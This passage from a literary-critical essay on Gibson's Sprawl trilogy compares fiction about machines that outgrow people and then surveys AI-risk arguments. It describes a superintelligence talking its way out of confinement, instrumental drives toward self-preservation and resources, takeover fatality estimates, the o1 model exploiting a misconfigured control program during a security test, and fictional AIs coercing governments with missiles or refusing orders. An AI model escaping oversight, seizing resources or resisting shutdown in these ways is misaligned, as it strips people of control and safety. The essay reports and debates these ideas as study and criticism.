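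The plot to kidnap Angie is 3Jane's as well. Her files supply the blackmail material that forces Molly, now calling herself Sally Shears, to take part. Colin thinks 3Jane acted out of envy, because Angie had the potential to become "very central to things". Blatchford objects that a recording in a disconnected box could hardly organise a kidnapping. That objection is fair unless 3Jane set the scheme going earlier through the people who still work for her.

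Once the aleph is connected to the matrix, 3Jane can certainly reach visitors. The aleph appears there as an enormous form that nobody can identify, and Tick, a London hacker, tells Kumiko that three quarters of humanity is watching. He thinks of cyberspace as a fixed landscape, and until now the biggest things in it have belonged to corporations. The merger of Wintermute and Neuromancer, a far more important event, had not changed that landscape. When Kumiko and Tick go to look at the form, 3Jane seizes them. She builds a Tokyo park out of Kumiko's memories and appears in it as Kumiko's dead mother. Colin sees through the trick and gets them out.

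### Gentry and the Shape

Gentry believes that cyberspace has a Shape, an overall form, and he cares about little else. *The Shape of the Reality* (Fray 2006), a student essay from Brown University, quotes the passage in which Slick questions this belief. Slick once watched a programme about the shape of the universe and couldn't see how the universe could have one, because a shape needs something around it, and that something would be part of the universe too. He also doubts that cyberspace is like a universe, since it is just a way of representing data. The Fission Authority has always looked like a big red Aztec pyramid, but it could look like anything it wanted, and big companies hold copyrights on how their data look.

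The aleph delights Gentry. "We carried an entire universe across a bridge tonight," he tells Slick, and he adds the hermetic maxim that what is above is like what is below. If a small thing can have the same form as a large one, somebody holding the aleph could in principle study the whole matrix from outside, a view Gentry has never had. The critic Brian McHale, whom Yadav quotes, similarly compares cyberspace to the castles and walled gardens of medieval romance, which served as scale models of a world, and by that comparison the aleph is a scale model of a scale model.

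Inside the aleph, Gentry meets Bobby and listens to his account of how two machines became something greater than the sum of their parts. Amused, Gentry says that Bobby has been "playing cause and effect", while he himself has been looking for "shapes in time". He laughs and says the truth is a little more complicated. Blatchford thinks this sort of talk only mystifies what was already obscure, and the laugh does seem to have that effect.

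The last chapter, however, answers one of Slick's objections. If there is a second matrix somewhere else, then the first isn't everything there is, and it has an outside. Slick's point about the pyramid still stands, because the way the matrix looks from outside may not mean anything.

### The deaths at Factory

Molly brings Angie to Factory while mercenaries working for 3Jane are attacking it. In her final trance, Angie sees a history of machine intelligence, part of which Rucker copied out. It runs from stone circles and clocks through steam-driven looms, vacuum tubes and transistors to silicon, which is nearing its limits. Next comes biosoft, her father's material, which made possible both the implant in her head and the device she is about to enter.

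Angie then reaches Bobby, and her body dies. The loa had foretold this as a marriage. Bobby's body dies too. Angie first perceives shifting planes of data that represent viewpoints, and she usually can't tell whose they are. She has gained a great deal of information by dying, but she isn't all-knowing.

Nagle (2006), in *Capitalism on Auto-Pilot*, another Brown student essay, finds it ironic that Angie leaves both her body and ordinary cyberspace by using the implant that Continuity, the AI of her employer Sense/Net, had been trying to destroy. Continuity later appears in the afterlife too, and Angie learns that it is her cousin because it also comes from Maas biochips. Blatchford remarks that, by this reasoning, the firm's other products should have been let in as well.

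Molly walks away across the toxic landfill around Factory. The Judge, a huge headless robot that Slick built as a sculpture, clumps along beside her, carrying on its back the aleph and the solar cells that power it. Inside the aleph, Angie and Bobby live in a country house where the wildflowers do not fade. The Finn, who has also died, calls on them. Earlier in the book he was a recording in an armoured shrine in an alley, giving advice in return for offerings. 3Jane is there too, much subdued, and Angie has forgiven her. According to Blatchford, the aleph even has horses, which are extinct outside. This is evidence against Yadav's claim that the trilogy's virtual worlds leave animals out.

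### The drive

In the final scene, Bobby and the Finn take Angie for a drive, with Colin along. She asks why things changed. The Finn says it is less a why than a what, and reminds her that the loa had mentioned another. Colin says that when the matrix became sentient, it "simultaneously became aware of another matrix, another sentience." This confuses Angie, who understands cyberspace to be the sum total of data in the human system, as the children's programme Case overheard in *Neuromancer* defined it. The Finn agrees with the definition but says nobody is talking about anything human. Bobby says the other matrix was somewhere else, and Colin says it was in "Centauri."

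The Finn admits to Angie that it's hard to explain why the matrix split into "all those hoodoos" when it met the other one, but he says she'll get the idea when they arrive. She asks whether they are telling her the truth, and he answers that they'll be there in a New York minute.

None of Angie's three informants witnessed the meeting. When the machines merged, the Finn was a living dealer in stolen software, Bobby was a child, and nobody had yet made the chips that Colin runs on. Still, they agree with what the loa told her, and they add the location. In *Neuromancer* the merged mind spoke of finding its "own kind", whereas Colin speaks of a matrix. If he means the word as Angie does, then the other mind arose out of computers that somebody in the Centauri system must have built, though the passengers don't raise this.

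In *Neuromancer* the merged mind finds the Centauri signal and talks about it but doesn't leave. Angie's party sets off in *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, years after the mind has broken up. The travellers are three recorded people and a guide program, without the loa, and one of them has to have the whole thing explained to her on the way. A common summary of the trilogy combines these events into one story, in which a machine god wakes up, loses interest in people and leaves for Centauri. Yadav also has the merged mind leave Earth at the end of *Neuromancer*, with Angie's party later following it.

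Other accounts are also unclear on this point. SuperSummary calls the meeting "ongoing", although the Finn speaks of it in the past tense. Blatchford writes that the free machines withdraw from human space, but he says in one place that they finally unite and in another that the Centauri mind has kept them from uniting. The Finn's remark fits the second statement better, because he describes a split and doesn't mention anyone mending it.

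### Working out the dates

The merged mind broke up too soon to have had an answer from Centauri. Gibson never states this timing, which is inferred from his dates and the distance to Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years. Even if the mind had sent a greeting on the day it formed, a reply would have taken about 8.8 years to arrive.

| Years after the merger | In the novels | The message |
|---|---|---|
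| 0 | The merged mind tells Case it has found another in old recordings | Leaves Earth |
| 4.4 | Between *Neuromancer* and *Count Zero* | Reaches Centauri |
| About 7 | *Count Zero*: the mind is in pieces, and the loa have already dealt with Christopher Mitchell | The answer is still nearly two years away |
| 8.8 | Between *Count Zero* and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* | The earliest possible answer reaches Earth |
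| About 15 | *Mona Lisa Overdrive* | The answer is some six years old |

The break must have come well before the seventh year, because Mitchell needed time to turn the loa's gifts into biosoft and a career. If it came before the middle of the fifth year, the Centauri mind hadn't yet received the greeting and can't have responded to it. Any answer would have arrived after the mind it was addressed to was gone. Blatchford puts the third book fourteen years after the first, while Continuity's dates give about fifteen, but the difference doesn't change these conclusions.

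The merged mind's information about the Centauri mind was about half a century old, or older, when it found the signal. The signal was in recordings from the 1970s. A character in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* owns a paperweight made for the centenary of the Battle of Britain, so Blatchford dates the novel after 2040. That puts the merger in the mid-2020s or later, when the recordings were at least 45 years old. The signal had also taken about four years to reach Earth.

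The "knowing" the loa speaks of therefore rests either on the old recordings or on something Gibson never explains. The merged mind could have used every antenna it controlled to pick up whatever was still coming in from Centauri, without waiting. Unless it did that or had a faster channel, the two minds never met in any ordinary sense, and the merged mind broke up over something it had heard and perhaps understood too well.

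The Finn's claim that they will arrive in a New York minute is easier to defend than it looks. A signal would take more than four years to reach Centauri as measured on Earth, but a recorded mind that travelled as a signal would experience nothing on the way and might seem to itself to arrive at once. The mind would need a transmitter, though, and the aleph is on the back of a robot in New Jersey. It would also need something at the other end willing to receive and run it.

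### A transcendence, an evasion or a joke

Early reviews of *Mona Lisa Overdrive* were mostly favorable, including those in *Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly*. The science-fiction writer Thomas Disch was less enthusiastic in his December 1988 *New York Times* review, "Lost in Cyberspace". He found the novel disappointing only in retrospect, since chapter by chapter it offered "a sufficiency of non-nutritive fun". The critic Gareth Branwyn praised how its four plots came together in a "seamless conclusion". Rucker also enjoyed the book, but he noted that near the end everyone is racing around doing things and explaining them, as in the last pages of a Raymond Chandler mystery.

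That is true of the kidnapping and blackmail threads but not of Centauri. A later review on Kara.Reviews calls the ending "open-ended and curious" and criticizes Gibson for not saying more about an intelligence he has been hinting at since the first book.

Academic critics have disagreed more sharply. Nagle and Yadav both read the ending as a transcendence, but Nagle discusses only Angie's escape from matter, while Yadav connects the ending with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was drawing human minds together into a single sphere of thought, the noosphere. In Yadav's comparison, a paradise that people reach through a hard drive replaces the flawed human world. He also reasonably considers the travellers' fate ambiguous. Teilhard expected minds to unite, but the people in the aleph keep their separate personalities, old quarrels and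 manner of speaking, and the only mind in the trilogy that did achieve unity fell apart.

The science fiction critic Scott Bukatman defended the open ending. He wrote that Gibson uses cyberspace as "a method of conceiving the inconceivable". If so, a plain answer about Centauri would have defeated the purpose. Another critic, Darko Suvin, called the ending "tired old stuff" and saw it as the last step in Gibson's move from a critical to an escapist use of cyberspace.

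Blatchford sides with Suvin. He argues that in the earlier books the machines' strangeness explained their odd behaviour, and now that this no longer satisfies anyone, Gibson brings in an alien to explain the machines. The novel ends before revealing the truth, which he calls "an ending, but no resolution". He also objects that 3Jane gets into heaven despite her crimes, while Gentry and Beauvoir do not. He adds that nothing improves for the people left behind, apart from Mona, the young prostitute whom 3Jane's agents altered to look like Angie and who takes over Angie's career.

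Blatchford explains the change by the politics of the time. When Gibson wrote *Neuromancer*, the West was in economic trouble and afraid of nuclear war. By 1988 the American economy had recovered and the superpowers had signed an arms treaty, so an apocalypse no longer seemed necessary or even desirable. This may be part of the explanation, but Blatchford also finds the physical world of *Mona Lisa Overdrive* slightly worse than that of *Neuromancer*, which would be odd if Gibson had become more content.

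His best objection is about whether the travellers should believe any of it, since everything they perceive inside the aleph reaches them through machines and they can't test it. The novel supports him, because 3Jane has already used the aleph to show a visitor a park that wasn't there and a mother who was dead. Borges had the same worry, and his narrator decides at the end of the story that the Aleph in the cellar was a false one. On the other side, Colin exposed 3Jane's trick and is one of those telling Angie about Centauri, although someone else answers when she asks if it's the truth.

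Much suggests that Gibson was at least partly joking. Blatchford notices that the drive resembles the end of the film *Repo Man*, in which a car carries its passengers off into the sky. Earlier in the novel, Mona passes a street preacher who promises the Rapture, when believers will be taken up to heaven. He uses a hologram of Jesus that turns green and vanishes when he adjusts the controls. Mona remembers his words during the battle at Factory. Shortly afterwards, two people are taken up into the aleph, a box that depends on solar cells.

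The joke is good, but it doesn't clear Gibson of evasion. He could leave Centauri as a bare name at the end of *Neuromancer* because nothing in the plot depended on it. In the third book he makes it the cause of the break-up, which leads to the loa, the deals and what was done to Angie as a child. Blatchford grants that showing the alien would have risked banality, as many bad films have proved. But Gibson could have kept the alien offstage and still had the Finn tell Angie, during their car ride, one thing the merged mind learned.

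## Machines that withdraw from people in other fiction

When the merged mind tells Case that it talks to its own kind, it takes neither of the roles that fiction usually gives a powerful machine, ruling people or serving them. Parts of Gibson's story had precedents by 1984. A machine that sought out its equal had appeared in print in 1966, and one that lost interest in people in 1973. Precedents are harder to find for what happens to Gibson's machine afterwards.

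Stories about leaving ordinary life behind are older still, but at first people were the ones who left. SF Encyclopedia, a reference work on science fiction, counts Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) among the classic treatments of the theme and regards the climax of Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) as a clear homage to it. In both books, humanity passes into a state that no outsider can understand. When the machines leave instead, people remain, and the writer has to decide what those people do next.

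### Colossus finds its counterpart (1966)

In *Colossus*, by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the United States of North America gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of its nuclear missiles. The President expects an unemotional machine to keep the peace better than people can. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and asks for a communications link to it. The Soviet machine, Guardian, asks its makers for the same thing.

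Colossus and Guardian start with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories beyond anything people know, too fast for the people on either side to follow. Both governments are alarmed and cut the line. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will stop its missile until the line is open again. The leaders give in. The machines destroy the missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people.

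Much of this anticipates *Neuromancer*. Two machines join against the wishes of the authorities, and they first want each other's company. But Colossus also wants to run the world. The machines order the deaths of Guardian's chief scientist and several of his colleagues, and when Americans sabotage a warhead, Colossus fires a missile at Los Angeles. It assures its inventor, Charles Forbin, that people will one day love it.

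Colossus, the computer in D. F. Jones's trilogy, never withdraws. In the 1974 sequel a sect worships it, and in the third book (1977) Martians have disabled it because they want half of the Earth's oxygen. Jones also introduced minds from another world before Gibson did, though his Martians come to take something.

### Golem XIV and Honest Annie (1973 and 1981)

The machines in *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, do lose interest in people. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the complete work, including the machines' departure, in 1981. He presents it as a set of lectures by a supercomputer, with a foreword by one scientist, Irving Creve, and an afterword by another, Richard Popp, written after the supercomputer has gone. The English version is in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*.

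Creve's foreword tells how the American military set out to build a machine that could act as its sole strategist. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and the army scraps it. Golem XIV tells a panel of experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and sticks to this when they threaten to dismantle it. Its more powerful successor, Honest Annie, goes through nine months of education and then stops answering altogether. A fourth machine informs a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, meaning questions about what exists, and a general tries to attack it. Creve puts the cost at $276 billion, for which the country got "a set of luminal philosophers". (The machines run on light.)

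Lem knew stories in which the machine takes over. In the foreword, a sociologist writes a best seller predicting that the strategist will enslave humanity, either alone or through a secret pact with a Russian computer. That is nearly the plot of *Colossus*, though Lem doesn't name Jones. He includes the prediction only to have the opposite happen.

Golem keeps talking to people for years. The Pentagon lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures, jokes, and on some days ignores everyone. It takes an interest in a few people whose talents cross several fields. It has no personality of its own but can adopt any it likes, much as the merged mind uses the Finn's face to talk to Case. In *Lem's Opinion*, a short comment on the book, Lem says he had concluded that a mind can exist without a character, and that simulating one would only constrain Golem.

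Then Golem falls silent too. Popp thinks both machines fell silent mainly because, for purely physical reasons, they could not develop any further on this planet. People's behaviour was a lesser reason. A group called the Hussites had repeatedly plotted to destroy the machines and failed. Popp believes that Annie was behind the failures, and he compares her attitude to that of a man who chases flies away and swats them if they keep coming back, without wondering about their motives. Golem, by contrast, thought violence senseless, like using force on a geometry problem. Popp thinks its last lecture contained a reassurance that people would not be treated like the flies. He admits that his evidence is circumstantial.

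After Golem leaves, television commentators claim that it was already in decay when it gave the lecture, and a theory spreads that greater intellectual power can last only a short time. Popp attributes these views to people's relief at being rid of a superior. Gibson's merged mind, which breaks up within seven years, would fit the theory.

Lem and Gibson also imagine alien intelligence differently. Golem tells its audience that their interstellar neighbours, rather than signalling, have spent millions of years on vast engineering works whose side effects astronomers mistake for violent natural events. For Lem, then, an advanced mind seems silent from outside, whereas Gibson's merged mind finds another of its kind in old recordings of a signal.

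So Lem clearly wrote about machines that turn away from people before Gibson did, and his machines turn away more completely than Gibson's. The English translation came out only in the mid-1980s, too late to have shaped *Neuromancer*. Gibson could have read it before he finished *Count Zero*, but when he talked about his materials he mentioned a magazine article, Cornell's boxes and Burroughs. Lem wrote that readers should take Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek", and that he was less of a misanthrope than his machine.

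### A Core that leaves but keeps its hold (1989–1997)

Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* appeared the year after *Mona Lisa Overdrive*. Its artificial intelligences, the TechnoCore, declared independence from humanity long before the story starts, yet they still supply the technology that holds together an empire of more than two hundred planets. One faction of the Core wants to keep humanity, a second wants to be rid of it, and a third cares only about building a machine god, the Ultimate Intelligence. A blog entry on bubbles.town rightly points out that people who discuss advanced AI tend to imagine a single machine with one opinion of human beings instead.

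Simmons took the idea of minds evolving towards a god from Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit with whom Yadav compares Gibson. Saunders says in *What Hyperion Saw* that the Core is pursuing its own version of Teilhard's end point. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the Core's future god is at war with a god that has grown out of humanity. One of the three parts of the human god flees into the past to hide among people.

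The Core's separation is partly a sham. Its members have been using the brains of travellers who pass through its instant portals as computing power, so they need people much more than they admit. Humanity's leader has the portals destroyed, which cuts the planets off from one another and ruins their common civilisation. In the last two novels the Core returns as the secret partner of the Catholic Church, whose members carry a parasite that can resurrect them.

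### Vinge keeps the gods at a distance (1992)

Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", had trouble writing stories about it. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers into the far future find that nearly everyone else has vanished, and some suspect that humanity turned into something greater. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on Vinge's work, explains that in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he needed a way to avoid having everyone disappear into a singularity, which would be "the end of all stories". He therefore gave different regions of the novel's galaxy different physical rules. Ships in the Beyond can travel faster than light, but machines there can at most match human minds. Superhuman minds can exist only further out, in the Transcend.

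Kirkus Reviews describes the inhabitants of the Transcend in *A Fire Upon the Deep* as "godlike Powers" whom many races of the Beyond aspire to join. Most Powers soon stop dealing with lesser minds, and nobody in the Beyond is sure whether they have died, moved on or grown bored. Scholars who study the Powers call their subject applied theology.

Human researchers wake an ancient and harmful Power, the Blight, which *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026) describes as seeking power with no moral regard for what it considers lesser life. Another Power, Old One, has kept an unusual interest in the Beyond and operates a human agent there, Pham Nuwen. The Blight kills Old One, but Old One leaves part of itself in Pham's head. The characters call this remnant "godshatter", and Pham uses it against the Blight without fully understanding what he is doing.

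This resembles Gibson's plot in outline, since in both a great mind meets another, falls to pieces, and acts through a human being. According to SF Encyclopedia, Pham has to lose his direct link to the Power because he could not otherwise be a humanly credible character. Gibson may have had the same concern, though he never said so. *Count Zero* needed data thieves, and a mind that is the whole matrix would leave them very little to do.

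### Leaving together: Banks and Her

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, it is normal for an old civilisation to Sublime, or leave the material universe for a richer existence in other dimensions. The people and machines usually go all at once, and hardly anyone comes back. The Minds, the superintelligent machines that run the Culture, could do the same, but nearly all of them stay to look after their people and to interfere, with good intentions, in other societies.

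In *Look to Windward* (2000), any artificial intelligence built without its makers' cultural biases Sublimes at once. So the Minds stay because their makers gave them something to care about in the material universe. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows a civilisation in its last days before Subliming, while less advanced species wait to scavenge what it leaves behind.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is the gentlest of these stories, and nobody in it is physically hurt. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer. He learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. The operating systems work out how to run without matter, then all leave together. When Samantha says goodbye, she tells Theodore that she still loves him, but that being with him has become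 like reading a book whose words are drifting endlessly far apart. Theodore writes an apology to his former wife and sits on the roof with a friend whose operating system has also left.

### What is Gibson's own

Taken together, these works show what each writer thought would happen when a machine met something on its own level.

| Work | The machine's equal | What comes of the meeting | How the machines deal with people |
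|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | Guardian, its Soviet counterpart | They join and take power | Orders, backed by missiles |
| *Golem XIV* (1973, 1981) | Honest Annie, who is in fact its superior | Both fall silent | Lectures, then nothing |
| Gibson's trilogy (1984–1988) | A mind in the Centauri system | The merged mind breaks up | Its fragments make deals as loa |
| Culture novels (1987–2012) | Other Minds, and those that have already Sublimed | A few leave, most stay | Open, affectionate management |
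| *Hyperion* novels (1989–1997) | A god that grew out of humanity | War | Hidden control, later through a church |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | The Blight, for Old One | Old One dies and leaves a remnant | Through a human agent |
| *Her* (2013) | The other operating systems | They leave together | Friendship and love, then goodbye |

Gibson's merged mind is the only one that falls apart after coming to know another. Vinge's Old One is the closest case, but Vinge's novel came later and the Old One is attacked. Gibson's mind has no enemy, and nothing the loa tell Angie suggests that the Centauri mind meant it harm.

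In Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light* (1967), the rulers of a colonised planet use advanced technology to pose as the Hindu gods, so Gibson's idea of taking over an existing pantheon was not new. The hackers in Vinge's *True Names* (1981) picture their network as a world of magic and call themselves warlocks. People choose the roles in both stories, whereas the machines in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* choose their own. Simmons's Core also uses an existing religion, about eight years later, but it stays behind the scenes and never poses as God or a saint. Ordinary Catholics in those novels don't know that they are dealing with machines, while Beauvoir and Lucas know that their loa live in a computer network.

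Gibson also reverses the usual order of events. Golem and Samantha talk to people first, then outgrow them and leave. The merged mind has least to do with people while it is whole, and its fragments then spend years making deals with them. Gibson has a better claim to being an early writer on machines that come back, broken up and in need of help, than on machines that withdraw. The second description fits only the last few pages of *Neuromancer*, and Lem had written about withdrawal before him.

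These dates don't prove that any later writer borrowed from an earlier one. Simmons acknowledged the influence of the novelist Jack Vance and of *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly's book on self-organising machines. *A Finite Future* traces Vinge's regions to a storytelling problem that he could have encountered without reading Gibson.

Apple (2026) has announced a ten-part television adaptation of the first novel for 22 January 2027, so new viewers will probably meet the merged mind only while it is whole. However, the cast list in Inverse's *Everything You Need To Know About Neuromancer* includes a character named Mitchell, a surname from *Count Zero*.

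## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would spare people

In *Golem XIV* and *Her*, the machines lose interest in people, who go on living much as they did before. Gibson's merged mind has found company in the Centauri system, but many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI would deny that this leaves it with no reason to trouble anyone on Earth. Their argument started before Gibson wrote his novels and reached its present form long after them.

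### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good raised an early version of this question in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow. He thought the outcome, a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

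Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But a machine could meet his definition without being docile.

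In *Neuromancer* the Turing agency exists to prevent an intelligence explosion. The Dixie Flatline tells Case that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", a line that Rucker copied out when he reread the book in 2023. Rucker thought the image hopelessly outdated, because current AI systems don't run in any particular place. The merged mind also escapes this threat by spreading through the matrix.

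In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and listed four ways it might happen. One was that a large computer network might "wake up", which is close to what the novels call When It Changed, although Gibson's network wakes only because two machines in it have merged.

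Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Wintermute gets free in much the same way, though it advises burglars instead of its owners. Vinge thought laws would fail too, because a ban would only ensure that someone else gets the machine first.

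Vinge had little but analogies for what would happen next. He thought extinction was possible but could imagine worse, and he told readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. Minds roughly equal to ours might survive as working parts of something larger, so devoted to one task that we would now put them in a mental hospital. Angie Mitchell, as the loa's horse, is a mild case. Vinge also revived Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He found it wonderful, but admitted that it is hard to say what the superior party gains by following it.

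In 2008 the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI that neither hates nor loves people could still kill them, because they are made of atoms it can use for something else. Similarly, people who drain a marsh to build houses may kill the frogs there without having anything against them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general case in 2012, in two claims. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom was arguing against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would conclude that it ought to be kind. Such a mind might understand exactly what people mean by kindness, and predict kind acts better than people can, without wanting to perform any. On a small scale, making a chess program stronger has never given it a goal outside chess.

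His other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some things help with almost any goal. A mind that wants to cure a disease and a mind that wants to calculate the digits of pi will both do better if they go on existing, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, and get better technology and more resources. So one can predict some of what a powerful mind will do without knowing its final goal. Together, the two claims suggest that an indifferent superintelligence could be dangerous, because its goal may have nothing to do with people but it will probably use things people need to achieve it.

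*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that ambitious plans are dangerous in themselves. On this view, if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious piece of technology, such as a fast-running copy of a human brain, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even though no malice went into it. This helps show why motive might not matter. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because a machine that people have trained does not pick its plans at random, and experts disagree mostly about how far its choices would differ from a random draw.

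### The price of a little sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) answers the obvious objection that a mind with the whole solar system to use could easily leave one small planet alone. Yudkowsky first posted it as a Twitter thread, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, later published it.

He imagines a mind that surrounds the Sun with collectors to catch its energy, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To spare people, the mind would have to leave a hole that lets sunlight reach Earth. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so its share of the light is *r*²/4*d*². With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

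Yudkowsky applies the same share to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault had about $170 billion, so the share comes to about $77. He will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He could if he wanted to, but then the gift would depend almost entirely on his wanting to give it and hardly at all on the size of his fortune.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, which is some five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. (Growing their food takes far more, because plants waste most of the light they receive.) A mind that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so even with a much smaller sun. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system is irrelevant, and he is right on this narrow point, because however little energy it would take to spare people, the mind would still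 have to want to.

This leaves open why a mind would want all the sunlight. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, and an AI might likewise settle for a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's short answer is that developers would not stop at such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky also argues that training a machine to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. His example is o1, a model OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer-security exercise that required it to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. The software had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program, and used it to start a fresh copy of the software that printed the text. Yudkowsky thinks it is hard to get the problem-solving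 ability without this tenacity, just as it is hard to get a champion chess program that lets you take its pawns freely. Even a lazy AI might build a servant that wasn't lazy, since that could take the least effort.

The o1 example is weaker support for his argument than he suggests. The model pursued an assigned goal in an unintended way, and its task was finished once it had the text. Persistence on a task is different from wanting the Sun. His point about developers is stronger because it depends on how companies behave, which we know a good deal about. Gibson's novels fit this point well, since the merged mind leaves the human economy running, and within fifteen years Sense/Net is using a new kind of AI, Continuity, to manage its stars.

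### Would a slight regard be enough?

The dispute since then has mostly been about very small amounts of kindness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates that the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone would be between a billionth and a trillionth of its total. People would spend a larger share than that on things they hardly care about, such as protecting wildlife or respecting gods they don't believe in. He argues that even a faint preference for human survival would outweigh such a tiny gain. He still thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions.

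Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, replied to hopes of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that even slight caring might not help. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want, among a billion other preferences, might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might instead decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them, or keep people but edit them to suit its other preferences, as people who love nature would still like to edit out the parasites.

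The supplement presents these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, but two of them resemble events in Gibson's novels. In one, the AI records everyone's mind, puts the recordings in a simulated world and leaves them alone there. The first person to master that world becomes its permanent dictator. 3Jane, alone with her recordings in the aleph, was partway to becoming such a dictator before Angie arrived. The AI Neuromancer also had a kind of regard for people, which it showed by keeping Linda Lee on a simulated beach.

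In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers a world in which AIs that act against their makers' intentions have already seized nearly all power. He agrees that everyone would die if these AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth that boils the oceans or strips the biosphere for material. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually own. Keeping people only as recordings might use a trillionth.

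Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people, whether from their own preferences or because somebody else would pay them. He sees perhaps a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would fail anyway. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month, or racing one another too hard to delay. They might also never get round to it, as people seldom get round to very small good deeds unrelated to their other business. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70 per cent. After accounting for deaths in the takeover itself and the small chance that AIs would actively want people dead, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die on average.

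Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the percentages deserve little weight, but they do show where the disagreement lies. One reader accepted the framework but could not put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people above 10 or 15 per cent. With that number in place of 85, the same multiplication implies that people would survive the industrial growth in about one takeover in ten. Nobody can measure this chance, which depends on how minds that don't exist yet will form their preferences.

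In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin objects to another part of this picture. He expects either fairly few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He says people would fight back, so the AIs are unlikely to kill them merely in passing. If he is right, a machine that at first ignored people might not stay indifferent, since it would have to notice them once they attacked the power stations.

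### Whether trade protects anyone

People might also survive by trading with the superintelligence. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country called Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in six hours and fifteen buns in four, while Sylvania needs ten hours to make either batch. If each country makes thirty hot dogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

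Both are better off, but only if the Sylvanians go on existing. Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work didn't always earn enough to feed them, and many were slaughtered for glue. Yudkowsky's test is whether people could use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. He says it would be odd if they could.

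Woodhouse similarly argues in *The Slow Way* that employers have always had to pay workers at least enough to live on and raise children, because they needed their work. An AI economy might not need people as workers or customers, in which case that minimum would disappear.

The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposes that people train AI systems to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and build institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Both sides would then commit to a bargain early, while each still has something to offer. Beauvoir and Lucas have no such institutions and rely on the loa's sense of family. Angie's father, who made the largest bargain, died.

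### What the merged mind needs

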